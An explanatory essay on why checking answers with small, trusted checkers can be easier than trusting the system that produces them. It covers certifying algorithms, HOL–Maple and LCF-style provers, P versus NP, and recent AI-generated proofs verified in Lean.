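# Why checking answers can be easier than building a trusted reasoner, and where that fails

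## The argument for checking answers instead of trusting the system that produces them

For many problems, checking an answer takes much less work than finding one. Splitting a large number into factors can be beyond the best computers, yet anyone who has the factors can confirm them by multiplying. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces the use of such checks back to al-Khwarizmi's ninth-century book on algebra, which described a partial check for multiplication.

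Computer scientists have built a general argument on this difference, and it now comes up often in discussions of AI models. If a simple test separates right answers from wrong ones, the system that produces them does not have to be reliable, because users can test each answer and discard those that fail. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook argues that generative AI's unreliability is therefore tolerable wherever verifying a solution is far easier than generating it.

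Suppose a user asks a computer algebra program, which manipulates formulas, for the integral of x·e^x, and it returns (x − 1)·e^x. The program may have used a textbook trick, a lookup table or an elaborate general algorithm for integration, and its code may be full of bugs. The user can still check the answer by differentiating it, because differentiation undoes integration. By the product rule, the derivative of (x − 1)·e^x is e^x + (x − 1)·e^x, which simplifies to the original function, x·e^x, so the answer is right regardless of how the program found it.

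The algebra program here is the generator, which is whatever produces candidate answers, such as a person, a search program, or an AI model. The procedure that differentiates and compares is the checker, often called a verifier in the literature. It takes a task and a candidate answer, then accepts or rejects the answer. A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, or does so only with a small stated probability. It is complete if every right answer has some form that it accepts. An incomplete checker may reject right answers, but this is less serious than accepting wrong ones. For example, a checker that differentiates correctly but cannot establish that e^x + (x − 1)·e^x and x·e^x are the same function will reject a correct integral.

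A checker can confirm an integral from the answer alone, but other tasks need a certificate, which is extra information returned with the answer that lets a checker confirm it. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. Two divisions show that 6 divides both numbers, but not that it is the largest number that does. McConnell and colleagues describe a version of Euclid's algorithm that also returns two multipliers, here −1 and 3, with 6 = (−1)·84 + 3·30. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must divide the right-hand side, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

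A checker's acceptance can be trusted only if the checker's code, the compiler that translated it, the hardware and the specification are all correct. Together these make up the trusted base. The specification is the precise statement of what counts as a right answer (in the first example, a function whose derivative is x·e^x at every real x). *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), a computer proof about the smallest possible sorting networks, lists what its result depends on. The logical core of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs, is in the trusted base. The search program is outside it because a second program checks the certificate that the search produces. That second program is also outside, because it has its own machine-checked proof. The unverified routine that reads the certificate from a file is outside too, because if it garbles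 the certificate, the result either fails the check or happens to be a valid certificate.

### Harrison and Théry's link between HOL and Maple

An early explicit statement of the argument comes from John Harrison and Laurent Théry, who in the 1990s connected HOL and Maple, two programs with opposite faults. HOL is a theorem prover, which derives every result from a few primitive rules of logic. Maple is a commercial computer algebra system. In a 1994 talk on the work, *Theorem Provers and Computer Algebra Systems*, Harrison called provers rigorous but hard to use and often very slow, and algebra systems powerful and easy to use but "deductively unsound". Maple gave 0 for the integral of √(x²) from −1 to 1, although the function is positive everywhere except at the origin and the true value is 1. Mathematica, a rival system, gave 0 for the integral of 1/√(x²) over the same interval, although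 that integral is infinite.

When HOL sent a problem to Maple and got a formula back, Harrison and Théry chose to check the formula rather than trust it. They could have accepted it outright, or accepted it provisionally and tagged every theorem that depended on it.

The talk's worked example is the integral of sin³u from 0 to t. Maple returned

−⅓ sin²t cos t − ⅔ cos t + ⅔.

HOL differentiated this and got −⅓(2 sin t cos²t − sin³t) + ⅔ sin t. That ought to equal sin³t, but HOL could not simplify it that far, and neither could Maple. So the leftover became a second problem for Maple. Write x for sin t and y for cos t. What remains to prove is that

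−⅓(2xy² − x³) + ⅔x − x³ = 0.

Maple factored the left side as −⅔x(y² + x² − 1). HOL confirmed the factorisation, an easy check, and the last factor is zero because sin²t + cos²t = 1. The derivative of Maple's formula is therefore sin³t. Since the formula is also 0 at t = 0, the fundamental theorem of calculus, already proved in HOL, shows that it equals the integral of sin³ from 0 to t.

Maple made both discoveries, but the proof does not depend on trusting either. The second is more relevant to mechanical checking because the check had stalled and Maple, though untrusted, supplied the missing step. A generator can therefore help check its own answer, provided that its help can also be checked.

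In *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple*, Harrison and Théry (1998) turned this into a general method of systematically separating the search for a solution from the checking of it. They related this separation to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have certificates that a program can check efficiently. They wanted to combine the strengths of the two kinds of system. Harrison (1996) had already explained in *Finding proofs and checking proofs* that this lets a formal system use mathematicians' usual heuristic methods without any loss of soundness.

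The way HOL stores theorems keeps it from accepting a wrong formula from Maple. Only the primitive rules can create an object of the type "theorem" (Harrison and Lee, *HOL Light Tutorial*, 2025). A bug in code that users build on top of these rules can make a proof fail, but it cannot produce a false theorem. In HOL Light, a later version of the prover, the code that everyone has to trust is about 430 lines long (*Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, 2013).

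The tutorial repeats the experiment with Maxima, a free algebra system, and runs into incompleteness almost immediately. Asked for an antiderivative of sin³x, Maxima correctly returned ⅓ cos³x − cos x. The checking routine differentiated this and tried to prove the result equal to sin³x by algebra alone, treating sine and cosine as unrelated. It stopped with an error, which meant rejecting a correct answer, though it never came close to accepting a wrong one. The routine succeeded once it could also use sin²x + cos²x = 1 and the multiple-angle formulas.

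### The premises

In general terms the argument has three premises:

1. The task has a sound checker.
2. The checker costs less to run than the generator.
3. The checker is simpler than the generator, so people can more easily establish that it is correct.

We can therefore trust an accepted answer if we trust the checker and the rest of the trusted base, no matter what system generated it.

The second and third premises tend to hold together, as they do for integration, but they matter for different reasons. The amount of work a check takes determines whether checking is practical. The checker's simplicity gives people a reason to believe the first premise, because someone has to establish that the checker is sound, and this is feasible for a short program with an obvious purpose.

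Some of the clearest figures on how much simpler a checker can be than the program it checks come from LEDA, a software library of graph and geometry algorithms. Its program for maximum matching, which picks as many edges of a graph as possible with no two sharing an endpoint, has 280 lines, and McConnell and colleagues report 26 lines for its checker. The program that decides whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without edges crossing has 900 lines, compared with 130 for its checkers.

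Even with a short checker, the user must understand why an accepted certificate proves the answer right. A program could output the complete log of its run as a certificate, and a checker could confirm that each step followed the program's instructions. That would show only that the program ran as written. To conclude that the answer is right, the user would also need a proof that the program is correct, which checking was supposed to make unnecessary. But the user does not need to know why certificates always exist. For example, it is hard to prove that every non-planar graph contains one of two forbidden patterns, but a user who is given such a pattern needs only the easy converse, that a graph containing it cannot be planar.

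A simple checker can justify belief in an answer even when checking takes longer than finding the answer. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and when no such values exist, some solvers can supply a proof of that. Harrison (2013) reported in *Combination and certification of proof tools* that checking the proof inside a theorem prover could take rather longer than the solver had taken to find it. For formulas that also contain "for all" and "there exists", checking was often slower by several orders of magnitude. Harrison still preferred checking to taking the tools' results on faith, because it keeps their "complicated and possibly buggy code" out of the trusted base.

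So the case for checking can survive without the second premise, but losing the third does more damage. If the checker is as complex as the generator, its soundness is as doubtful as the answer it is meant to confirm. Agreement between the two is then, at best, the kind of evidence that testing provides.

Where both asymmetries hold, the gains can be large. *Deciding Univariate Polynomial Problems Using Untrusted Certificates in Isabelle/HOL* (Li, Passmore and Paulson, 2015) describes a procedure that leaves the computationally demanding algebra to external tools such as Mathematica and uses Isabelle to check the evidence. In many cases, the procedure ran orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

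### What a trusted reasoner would have to guarantee

The alternative to checking answers is a trusted reasoner, a system that people rely on because someone has shown that its workings are correct. For an algebra program that integrates formulas, this would mean a proof that, for every formula a user might enter, differentiating the output gives back the input. Let S(x, y) mean that y is a right answer to task x, and let P(x) be the program's output on x. Trusting the reasoner requires showing that S(x, P(x)) holds for every x, whereas a check only has to show that S(x, y) holds for one task and one answer.

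A program can be wrong even when its algorithm has been proved correct. In 1991 LEDA acquired a planarity test based on one such algorithm. Two years later a researcher sent its developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it in the plane. They took some days to find the bug, which was in the code, which the proof did not cover. McConnell and colleagues add that fully verifying a program, strictly speaking, also means verifying the compiler, the operating system and the processor. Outsiders can hardly begin to verify commercial software. *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (2013), written after Mathematica gave three mathematicians completely erroneous results, points out that users cannot see the source code.

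Trusted reasoners are still a practical option in some areas. *A bi-directional extensible interface between Lean and Mathematica* (2021) lists, among the alternatives to checking each answer, projects that formally verify algebra algorithms and run them inside a proof assistant. A trusted reasoner also gives assurance about the next input, which checking cannot do. When a checker rejects an answer, it protects the user from an error but leaves them without an answer.

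Checking still requires a universal guarantee, because a checker's soundness must hold for every task and every candidate answer, including answers that no sensible generator would produce. But the proof now concerns a small program instead of a large one, so it may be feasible. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) took this approach for typical LEDA programs in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*. They formally verified the checkers and left the programs themselves unverified.

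### Conditions that can fail

Antiderivatives are a favorable example because you can check one by differentiating it. Definite integrals, whose answer may be just a number, are much harder to check, as Harrison noted in 2013. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk (2007) got two values from Maple for the integral of e^(−(x−1)²)/√x from 0 to infinity, about 0.41 from a formula and about 1.97 by numerical calculation. Differentiation can't check either number. Between 0 and 1, the exponential is at least 1/e and 1/√x integrates to 2, so that interval alone contributes at least 2/e, or about 0.74. This rules out 0.41 but doesn't confirm 1.97.

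Whether the argument applies therefore depends on the task, and on questions such as these:

- Is finding an answer really harder than checking one, or has nobody yet hit on a fast method?
- Does every right answer have a certificate short enough to check?
- Does the specification capture what the user wanted? A checker for sorting programs that tests only whether the output is in order will accept a list with half its entries missing.
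- Is the check cheaper than doing the work again, and if it is not, is the assurance worth the price?
- How often does the checker accept a wrong answer, and what happens when a generator submits thousands of candidates?
- Is there any test at all that competent people would agree on?

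## What P versus NP says about finding and checking

The P versus NP problem is a precise version, for a large class of tasks, of the question of whether finding an answer is harder than checking one. It belongs to complexity theory, the study of how much work computations need, and nobody has solved it.

P versus NP concerns yes-or-no questions about an input, such as whether a social network contains 300 people who are all friends with each other. A question is in P if some program answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps for an input of n symbols grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵.

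The definition of NP uses a relation R(x, y) between an input x and a possible certificate y, where the answer for x is yes exactly when some y satisfies R(x, y). To keep checking fast, y can be at most polynomially longer than x, and a program, called the checker, must decide in polynomial time whether R(x, y) holds. In the social network, y is a list of 300 names, and the checker looks up all 44,850 pairs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses this example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on his blog Computational Complexity, and adds that nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every set of 300.

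Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate y and work out the answer itself. P = NP would mean that every problem in NP is also in P. The definition of NP requires certificates only for yes-answers, so a user who is told that the network has no such group may get nothing to check.

### A satisfiability example

The standard example is satisfiability. In the usual version, a formula is made of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause has at least one true literal.

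A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses has 2^100, or about 1.27×10^30, possible assignments. A machine that tried a trillion per second would need about 40 billion years to try them all. Checking one assignment takes at most 1,290 look-ups, three per clause.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because nobody has to try every assignment. Modern solvers typically settle a formula of this size in a fraction of a second. Suppose a clause reads "a or not-b or c", and the solver has set a to false and b to true. Then c has to be true, which may force further values in other clauses. If two forced values clash, the solver finds which earlier choices caused the clash and adds a clause that forbids that combination. One new clause can rule out an enormous number of assignments. This method is called conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Does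 Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that satisfiability algorithms are now so good that people rarely meet an instance they cannot solve unless they go looking for one.

So the figure of 10^30 shows how bad brute force is, not how hard the problem is. Proving that finding is harder than checking would require ruling out every fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet.

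### Gödel's letter and NP-completeness

In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel raised a version of this question in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. He imagined a machine that takes a formula F and a number n and decides whether F has a proof of length n, and he asked how quickly the number of steps must grow with n for the best possible machine. If it grew only like n or n², he wrote, machines could entirely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, because one could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem. Gödel thought such slow growth was quite possible.

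Gödel's question fits the definition of NP. The input x consists of F and n, with n written as a row of n marks so that a proof of length n is not much longer than the input. The certificate y is the proof, and the checker is a program that goes through it line by line. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P = NP, a program could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems in 2000, complexity theorists joked that anyone who proved P = NP would earn all $7 million, because they could use the result to solve the other six.

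Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. His proof turns any NP problem's checker and an input x into a formula. The formula has a true-or-false variable for each fact about the checker's run, such as whether a given memory cell holds a 1 at a given step. A run of T steps can reach at most about T cells, so on the order of T² variables are enough. The formula's clauses require that the run starts with x in memory, that each step follows from the one before, and that the run ends in acceptance. They don't fix the variables that describe the certificate y, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when some certificate makes the checker accept x.

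A program can write the formula down in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for satisfiability would let us solve every problem in NP quickly. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete. Researchers have since found tens of thousands of them, including the general form of the friendship problem. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for all the others.

Leonid Levin, working independently in the Soviet Union, published similar results in 1973. He also described a search method that needs only a checker. It runs every possible program in rotation, gives each program of ℓ bits roughly 2^−ℓ of the time, and checks every output. If some program of ℓ bits finds answers in t steps, the rotation finds them in roughly 2^ℓ · t steps, plus the time for checking. So if P = NP, we already have a polynomial-time method for finding satisfying assignments. It would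 be useless in practice, since the extra factor is 2^1000 for a program of only 1,000 bits. The method is an extreme case of an untrusted generator, because nearly all the programs produce garbage, which the checker discards.

### Turning yes-or-no answers into a certificate

NP problems ask whether an answer exists, but users generally want the answer itself. For satisfiability, a procedure D that only says yes or no is enough to find one:

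1. Ask D whether the formula is satisfiable. If D says no, stop.
2. Set the first variable to true. Delete every clause that this makes true, and delete the variable's negation from the clauses that remain. Ask D about the shorter formula.
3. If D says yes, keep the value. If D says no, set the variable to false and simplify accordingly. The formula has a satisfying assignment, and none of them makes this variable true.
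4. Do the same for each remaining variable.

Suppose the formula is (not-a or b) and (not-a or not-b) and (a or c). D returns yes, so the formula is satisfiable. Setting a to true leaves "b and not-b", for which D returns no, so a must be false. Only the clause "c" then remains. D returns yes when b is set to true, and yes again when c is also set to true. Finding this assignment takes four questions for three variables, and a formula with 100 variables takes at most 101.

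Nobody has to trust D for this. A wrong yes from D makes the final assignment fail the check. A wrong no to a later question either leads to a failed check or does no harm. The only harmful error the check can't catch is a wrong no to the first question, because the search then ends without an assignment to check.

The same method works for every NP-complete problem, but not for every yes-or-no question that has certificates. For example, a factor certifies that a number is composite. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test for whether a number is prime, but the test does not reveal a composite number's factors, and no comparably fast factoring method for ordinary computers is publicly known. A different question, "does N have a factor between 2 and k?", is more useful. With reliable answers for every k, one could find the smallest factor by repeatedly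 halving the range, which takes about 1,024 questions for a 2,048-bit number.

### What P ≠ NP would and would not establish

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time program for satisfiability gives a wrong answer on infinitely many formulas. This is a claim about the worst case and how running time grows as formulas get longer without limit.

P ≠ NP implies nothing about how hard any particular formula is to solve, because for each formula there is a trivial program that prints the right answer at once. It also implies nothing about typical formulas, because the ones a given program fails on might be so contrived that nobody would ever encounter them.

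The line between polynomial and exponential time also doesn't always match the line between fast and slow. A program that takes n^100 steps is polynomial but needs 1.27×10^30 steps when n is 2, while one that takes 1.0001^n steps is exponential but needs only about 22,000 when n is 100,000. Fortnow warns on the blog Computational Complexity that even if P = NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still handle every problem people care about.

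In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that any algorithm for satisfiability with three-literal clauses needs, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The model found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, though still faster than any polynomial. The algorithm won't help anyone solve an actual formula. Using parameters from the paper that presents it, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version achieving the main bound tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. Fortnow predicts on Computational Complexity that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL.

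### Typical instances and Impagliazzo's five worlds

Typical tasks matter more than the worst case to someone deciding whether to rely on a checker. Russell Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five possible worlds we might live in. It compares them through a story about a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting problems that Gauss cannot solve and then showing the class the answers.

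Several of the worlds differ in whether one-way functions exist. A program can compute a one-way function f quickly, but given f(x) for a random x, any efficient program has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate.

| World | What is true there | Can the teacher embarrass Gauss? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something with much the same effect | No: Gauss can find any answer that the teacher can check |
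| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but NP problems are easy on average | Only by spending about as long looking for a hard problem as Gauss spends solving it |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | No: the teacher can set hard problems, but has no answers to show |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption is impossible | Yes |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Yes, and the teacher can also share the answer secretly with other pupils by talking in front of Gauss |

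A proof of P ≠ NP would leave the last four worlds open. In Heuristica, finding is harder than checking only on instances that people rarely encounter. With a one-way function f, by contrast, anyone can create a task that is hard to solve but easy to check by picking a random x, computing f(x) and asking for an input that gives the same value. The checker only has to apply f to the candidate and compare the results.

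Modern encryption depends on particular functions being one-way, which P ≠ NP would not guarantee. Basu and Sabin (2026) point out in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that even if computer scientists are right that P ≠ NP, AI could still find shortcuts for the problems on which encryption depends. Factoring, for example, is in NP, but nobody has shown that it is NP-complete, so a fast factoring algorithm would not prove P = NP.

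### Why a small checker would still be useful if P = NP

If someone proved P = NP and published a practical algorithm, finding an answer to a problem in NP would take at most polynomially longer than checking one. The premise that checking takes less computation would then be much weaker, but the checker could still be far simpler than the program that finds the answers.

People already use checkers for problems in P, such as planarity. LEDA's faulty planarity program showed why they are needed. A fast algorithm for satisfiability could well be more intricate than a planarity test, with more places for bugs. Its users could run the question-by-question search described above and check the resulting assignment with 1,290 look-ups.

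A proof of P = NP might also show that a fast algorithm exists without providing one. Levin's rotation would then be the only explicit method available, and it needs a checker.

But a practical algorithm for NP problems would make some checks worthless. A program that verifies a digital signature accepts a message as genuine because forging the signature is supposed to be too hard. With such an algorithm, an attacker could forge signatures that pass. The program would still work as designed, but its acceptance would no longer show who sent the message. A satisfying assignment or a pair of factors would still prove the answer right, however easily someone found it.

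### The algebraic version, VP ≠ VNP

On 3 December 2026, Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. Ten days earlier, AI models had settled its algebraic counterpart, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979.

Valiant's question concerns two functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both combine products that take one entry from each row and each column. The determinant subtracts half of these products, whereas the permanent adds them all. For the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450, as Gil (2026) calculates in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*. An n × n table has n! of these products. There are shortcuts that compute the determinant in polynomial time, but nobody had found one for the permanent.

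An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication, and can reuse intermediate results. VP contains the families of polynomials that circuits of size polynomial in n can compute, where n indexes the family and the degree and number of variables are also polynomial in n. VNP contains the families that can be written as Σ g(x, e), where g is in VP and e runs over all strings of m zeros and ones, with m polynomial in n. The string e resembles a certificate, but the sum includes the values for all 2^m strings, whereas NP requires only that one string work. Valiant showed that the permanent is complete for VNP in ordinary arithmetic, so proving VP ≠ VNP there means proving that no polynomial-size circuits compute the permanent.

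On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof by its Claude model, and OpenAI released one by its own model later the same day. Both companies supplied versions that a computer had checked in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives both lower bounds on the size of a circuit for the n × n permanent:

- Anthropic: 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3))
- OpenAI: 2^(c·(log n)^(5/4))

In each case c is some positive constant. A polynomial n^k equals 2^(k·log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds k·log n for any fixed k, so the circuits outgrow every polynomial. This can happen only at very large n. If c were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, Anthropic's bound would pass n^10 only when n exceeded 2^1000, and OpenAI's only when n exceeded 2^10000. The best known circuits have size around 2^n, which leaves a wide gap above both bounds. Even so, the advance was large. According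 to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), the best earlier bound for general circuits was on the order of t log t for a polynomial in t variables, which for the permanent is about n² log n.

These bounds do not settle P versus NP because they apply only to addition and multiplication. An ordinary program can also inspect the bits of a number and branch on what it finds, which may allow shortcuts that algebraic circuits lack. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow gives an example of how much weaker algebraic circuits could be. Deciding whether a two-layer circuit of ANDs and ORs ever outputs "true" is NP-complete. The algebraic counterpart is deciding whether a circuit computes anything other than the zero polynomial, which a program can do by trying random numbers. If a nonzero polynomial has degree 100 and each number is drawn from a million values, the chance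 that the result is zero is at most 1 in 10,000.

VNP also corresponds more closely to counting certificates than to deciding whether one exists. Nobody has shown that P = NP would make exact counting easy, so Gil goes too far in concluding that if P = NP, there must be some trick with bits that computes permanents better than addition and multiplication alone.

Proving that satisfiability needs Boolean circuits larger than any polynomial would separate P from NP. Known results are far weaker. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* obtained the first bound that grows faster than n, namely n√(log n), for a class of problems that includes all of NP and is probably far larger. Nobody has even ruled out a quadratic-time algorithm for satisfiability, although n² was one of the rates Gödel asked about in 1956.

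Experts disagree about how soon a proof might come. Fortnow does not expect one in his lifetime "by man or machine", because it would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible neural network. A reader of his blog replied that mathematicians eventually proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which also required ruling out every possible arrangement. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", in a post that Basu and Sabin quote. His confidence that P ≠ NP had changed much less. It fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then rose to 96% after VP ≠ VNP.

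### The Landau–Siegel proof as evidence

In October 2026 the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman suggested a different kind of evidence for P ≠ NP. An OpenAI model had proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, which would be a particular kind of exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, do not exist. Mathematicians had tried for decades to rule them out. The model's proof was eight pages long, and Bryce Kerr shortened it to six and Ben Green to five, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). Lichtman wrote on X that the existence of proofs like this strongly suggests P ≠ NP.

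An expert can check the five-page proof in a few hours, yet generations of experts failed to find it. This is at most weak evidence that P ≠ NP, because there is little reason to think it would be more likely if P ≠ NP than if P = NP. Even if P = NP, mathematicians did not have the fast algorithm, so they would have missed the proof anyway.

The discovery also shows that the search was easier than it had seemed. Five pages hold perhaps 15,000 characters, and there are more than 10^25,000 texts of that length in an alphabet of 50 symbols. The model can have tried only a tiny fraction of them, just as a SAT solver does not try all 2^100 assignments. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to Lichtman that "obvious" is always relative, and that many open problems have turned out to be obvious to AI.

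P versus NP is about how the work of finding proofs grows with their length. One theorem cannot show this, and a larger collection of results doesn't either. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's system had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. The unsolved problems may have no short proofs, or they may have short proofs that the system missed. Fortnow judged that none of the results brought P versus NP any closer to a solution.

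The Landau–Siegel proof does support a more modest claim about the generators people actually had. For mathematicians working on this problem, finding a proof was vastly harder than checking one, which is enough to make checking worthwhile whether or not P = NP.

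## Small proof checkers and the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis

An expert can check a five-page proof in a few hours, but nobody can read one that runs to millions of lines. A computer can check a proof that long if it is formal, meaning that every step follows from earlier ones by a rule from a fixed list. Mathematicians write formal proofs in proof assistants such as HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean.

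Until recently, formalizing a major proof took enormous effort. The formal version of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

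### How a program checks a formal proof

One common rule allows you to conclude B from A and "if A then B". Here is a short proof that uses it twice:

1. p (assumption)
2. if p then q (assumption)
3. if q then r (assumption)
4. q (from lines 1 and 2)
5. r (from lines 4 and 3)

At line 4, the checker looks up lines 1 and 2. It confirms that line 2 has the form "if A then B", that A matches line 1, and that B matches line 4. If line 5 cited line 2 instead of line 3, the check would fail, because line 2 starts with p, not q. The checker only compares symbols, so the result doesn't depend on what p, q and r mean or who wrote the proof.

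Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, so the rule above amounts to applying that function to a proof of p. Lean's kernel, the small part that checks every inference, confirms that the function's input has the required type.

People and AI models rarely write out such proofs in full. They write short commands, called tactics, and a program called the elaborator expands these into a complete proof for the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design". If the elaborator builds a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it.

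### Four designs with a small trusted part

In the 1970s Robin Milner and colleagues developed the theorem prover LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). An earlier version had stored every step of every proof and kept running out of memory, so Milner stored only the theorems and protected them with the type system of a new programming language, ML. HOL inherited this design, in which only the kernel's functions for the primitive rules can create theorems. The function for the rule above takes two theorems, checks that they fit together and returns the conclusion as a new theorem. Users have to trust the kernel and the ML system that runs it, but not the search procedures that call the kernel's functions.

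An LCF-style prover normally keeps no record of a proof's steps, so a sceptic has to run the same prover again. Automath, which the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began in 1967, wrote out complete proofs instead. Henk Barendregt later introduced the term "de Bruijn criterion" for the requirement that a proof assistant produce proofs that a simple independent program can check. Sceptics then have to trust only the checker, which they can write themselves, and the machine it runs on.

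Kurt Mehlhorn and others applied the same idea to everyday programs under the name "certifying algorithms". Suppose a program decides whether the nodes of a network can be split into two groups with no link inside either group. If it answers yes, it returns the groups, and if no, a closed loop with an odd number of links. Nodes along a loop would have to alternate between the groups, which is impossible with an odd number of links. The user has to trust a short checker and this argument about loops, but not the program that found the groups or the loop.

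George Necula's proof-carrying code (1997) deals with software from strangers. The computer that will run the software, called the host, has a safety policy, for example that a program must never read memory outside its own area. The process has four steps:

1. The supplier sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
2. The host works out, from the program itself, a formula that is provable only if the program is safe.
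3. The host checks that the supplier's proof is a proof of exactly this formula.
4. If the check succeeds, the host runs the program without monitoring its memory use.

If someone alters the program in transit, the host computes a different formula, and the old proof will generally not prove it. If it does, the altered program is safe too. The host's owner doesn't have to trust the supplier, the supplier's compiler or the method of finding the proof, but does have to trust the policy, the routine that computes the formula, the proof checker and the hardware. A program that passes may still give wrong answers, because the proof shows only that it follows the safety policy.

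Lean has features of both LCF and Automath. Its kernel has to accept every theorem before Lean treats it as proved, and Lean can also export the complete proof as a file for other programs to check.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The zeta function takes a complex number s and, when the real part of s is greater than 1, returns the sum 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … Mathematicians extend it to every other s except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the conjecture, if true, gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

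In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a smaller result while trying. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the company, announced a full proof that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 3. According to Alpöge, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

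Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, with a four-page note. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, roughly seven times as many lines as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), he explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 100 pages a day, that would take almost seven years to read.

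Seeing what the code claims to prove takes much less reading. *The Lean Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, shows that two of them contain the whole claim. One defines four statements, and the other proves these and Mathlib's own version of the Riemann hypothesis by citing theorems from the remaining files. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described Mathlib's version, so it was not written for this proof. Checking that a proof is valid does not check that its formal statement means what mathematicians intend.

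### Compiling and replaying the proof

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the blog Xena. He listed four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code. One is about meaning: is the theorem written in Lean the same as the one mathematicians have in mind? The other three are about the proof, which has to compile, establish that theorem and not depend on a kernel bug.

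Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks on the day of the release. This table gives results from Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, with clock times in UTC:

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | Finished at 16:43 |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | All accepted | Finished at about 18:17 |
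| Check the exported proof with nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| Check the exported proof with con-leche, a formally verified checker | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| Check every file with lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean | All accepted | Finished at about 21:55 |

Five files exceeded lean4lean's step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it. An older version of con-leche returned no verdict because it did not support one of the proof's definitions. Both are cases of incompleteness, which can delay acceptance of a correct proof but cannot cause a checker to accept an incorrect one.

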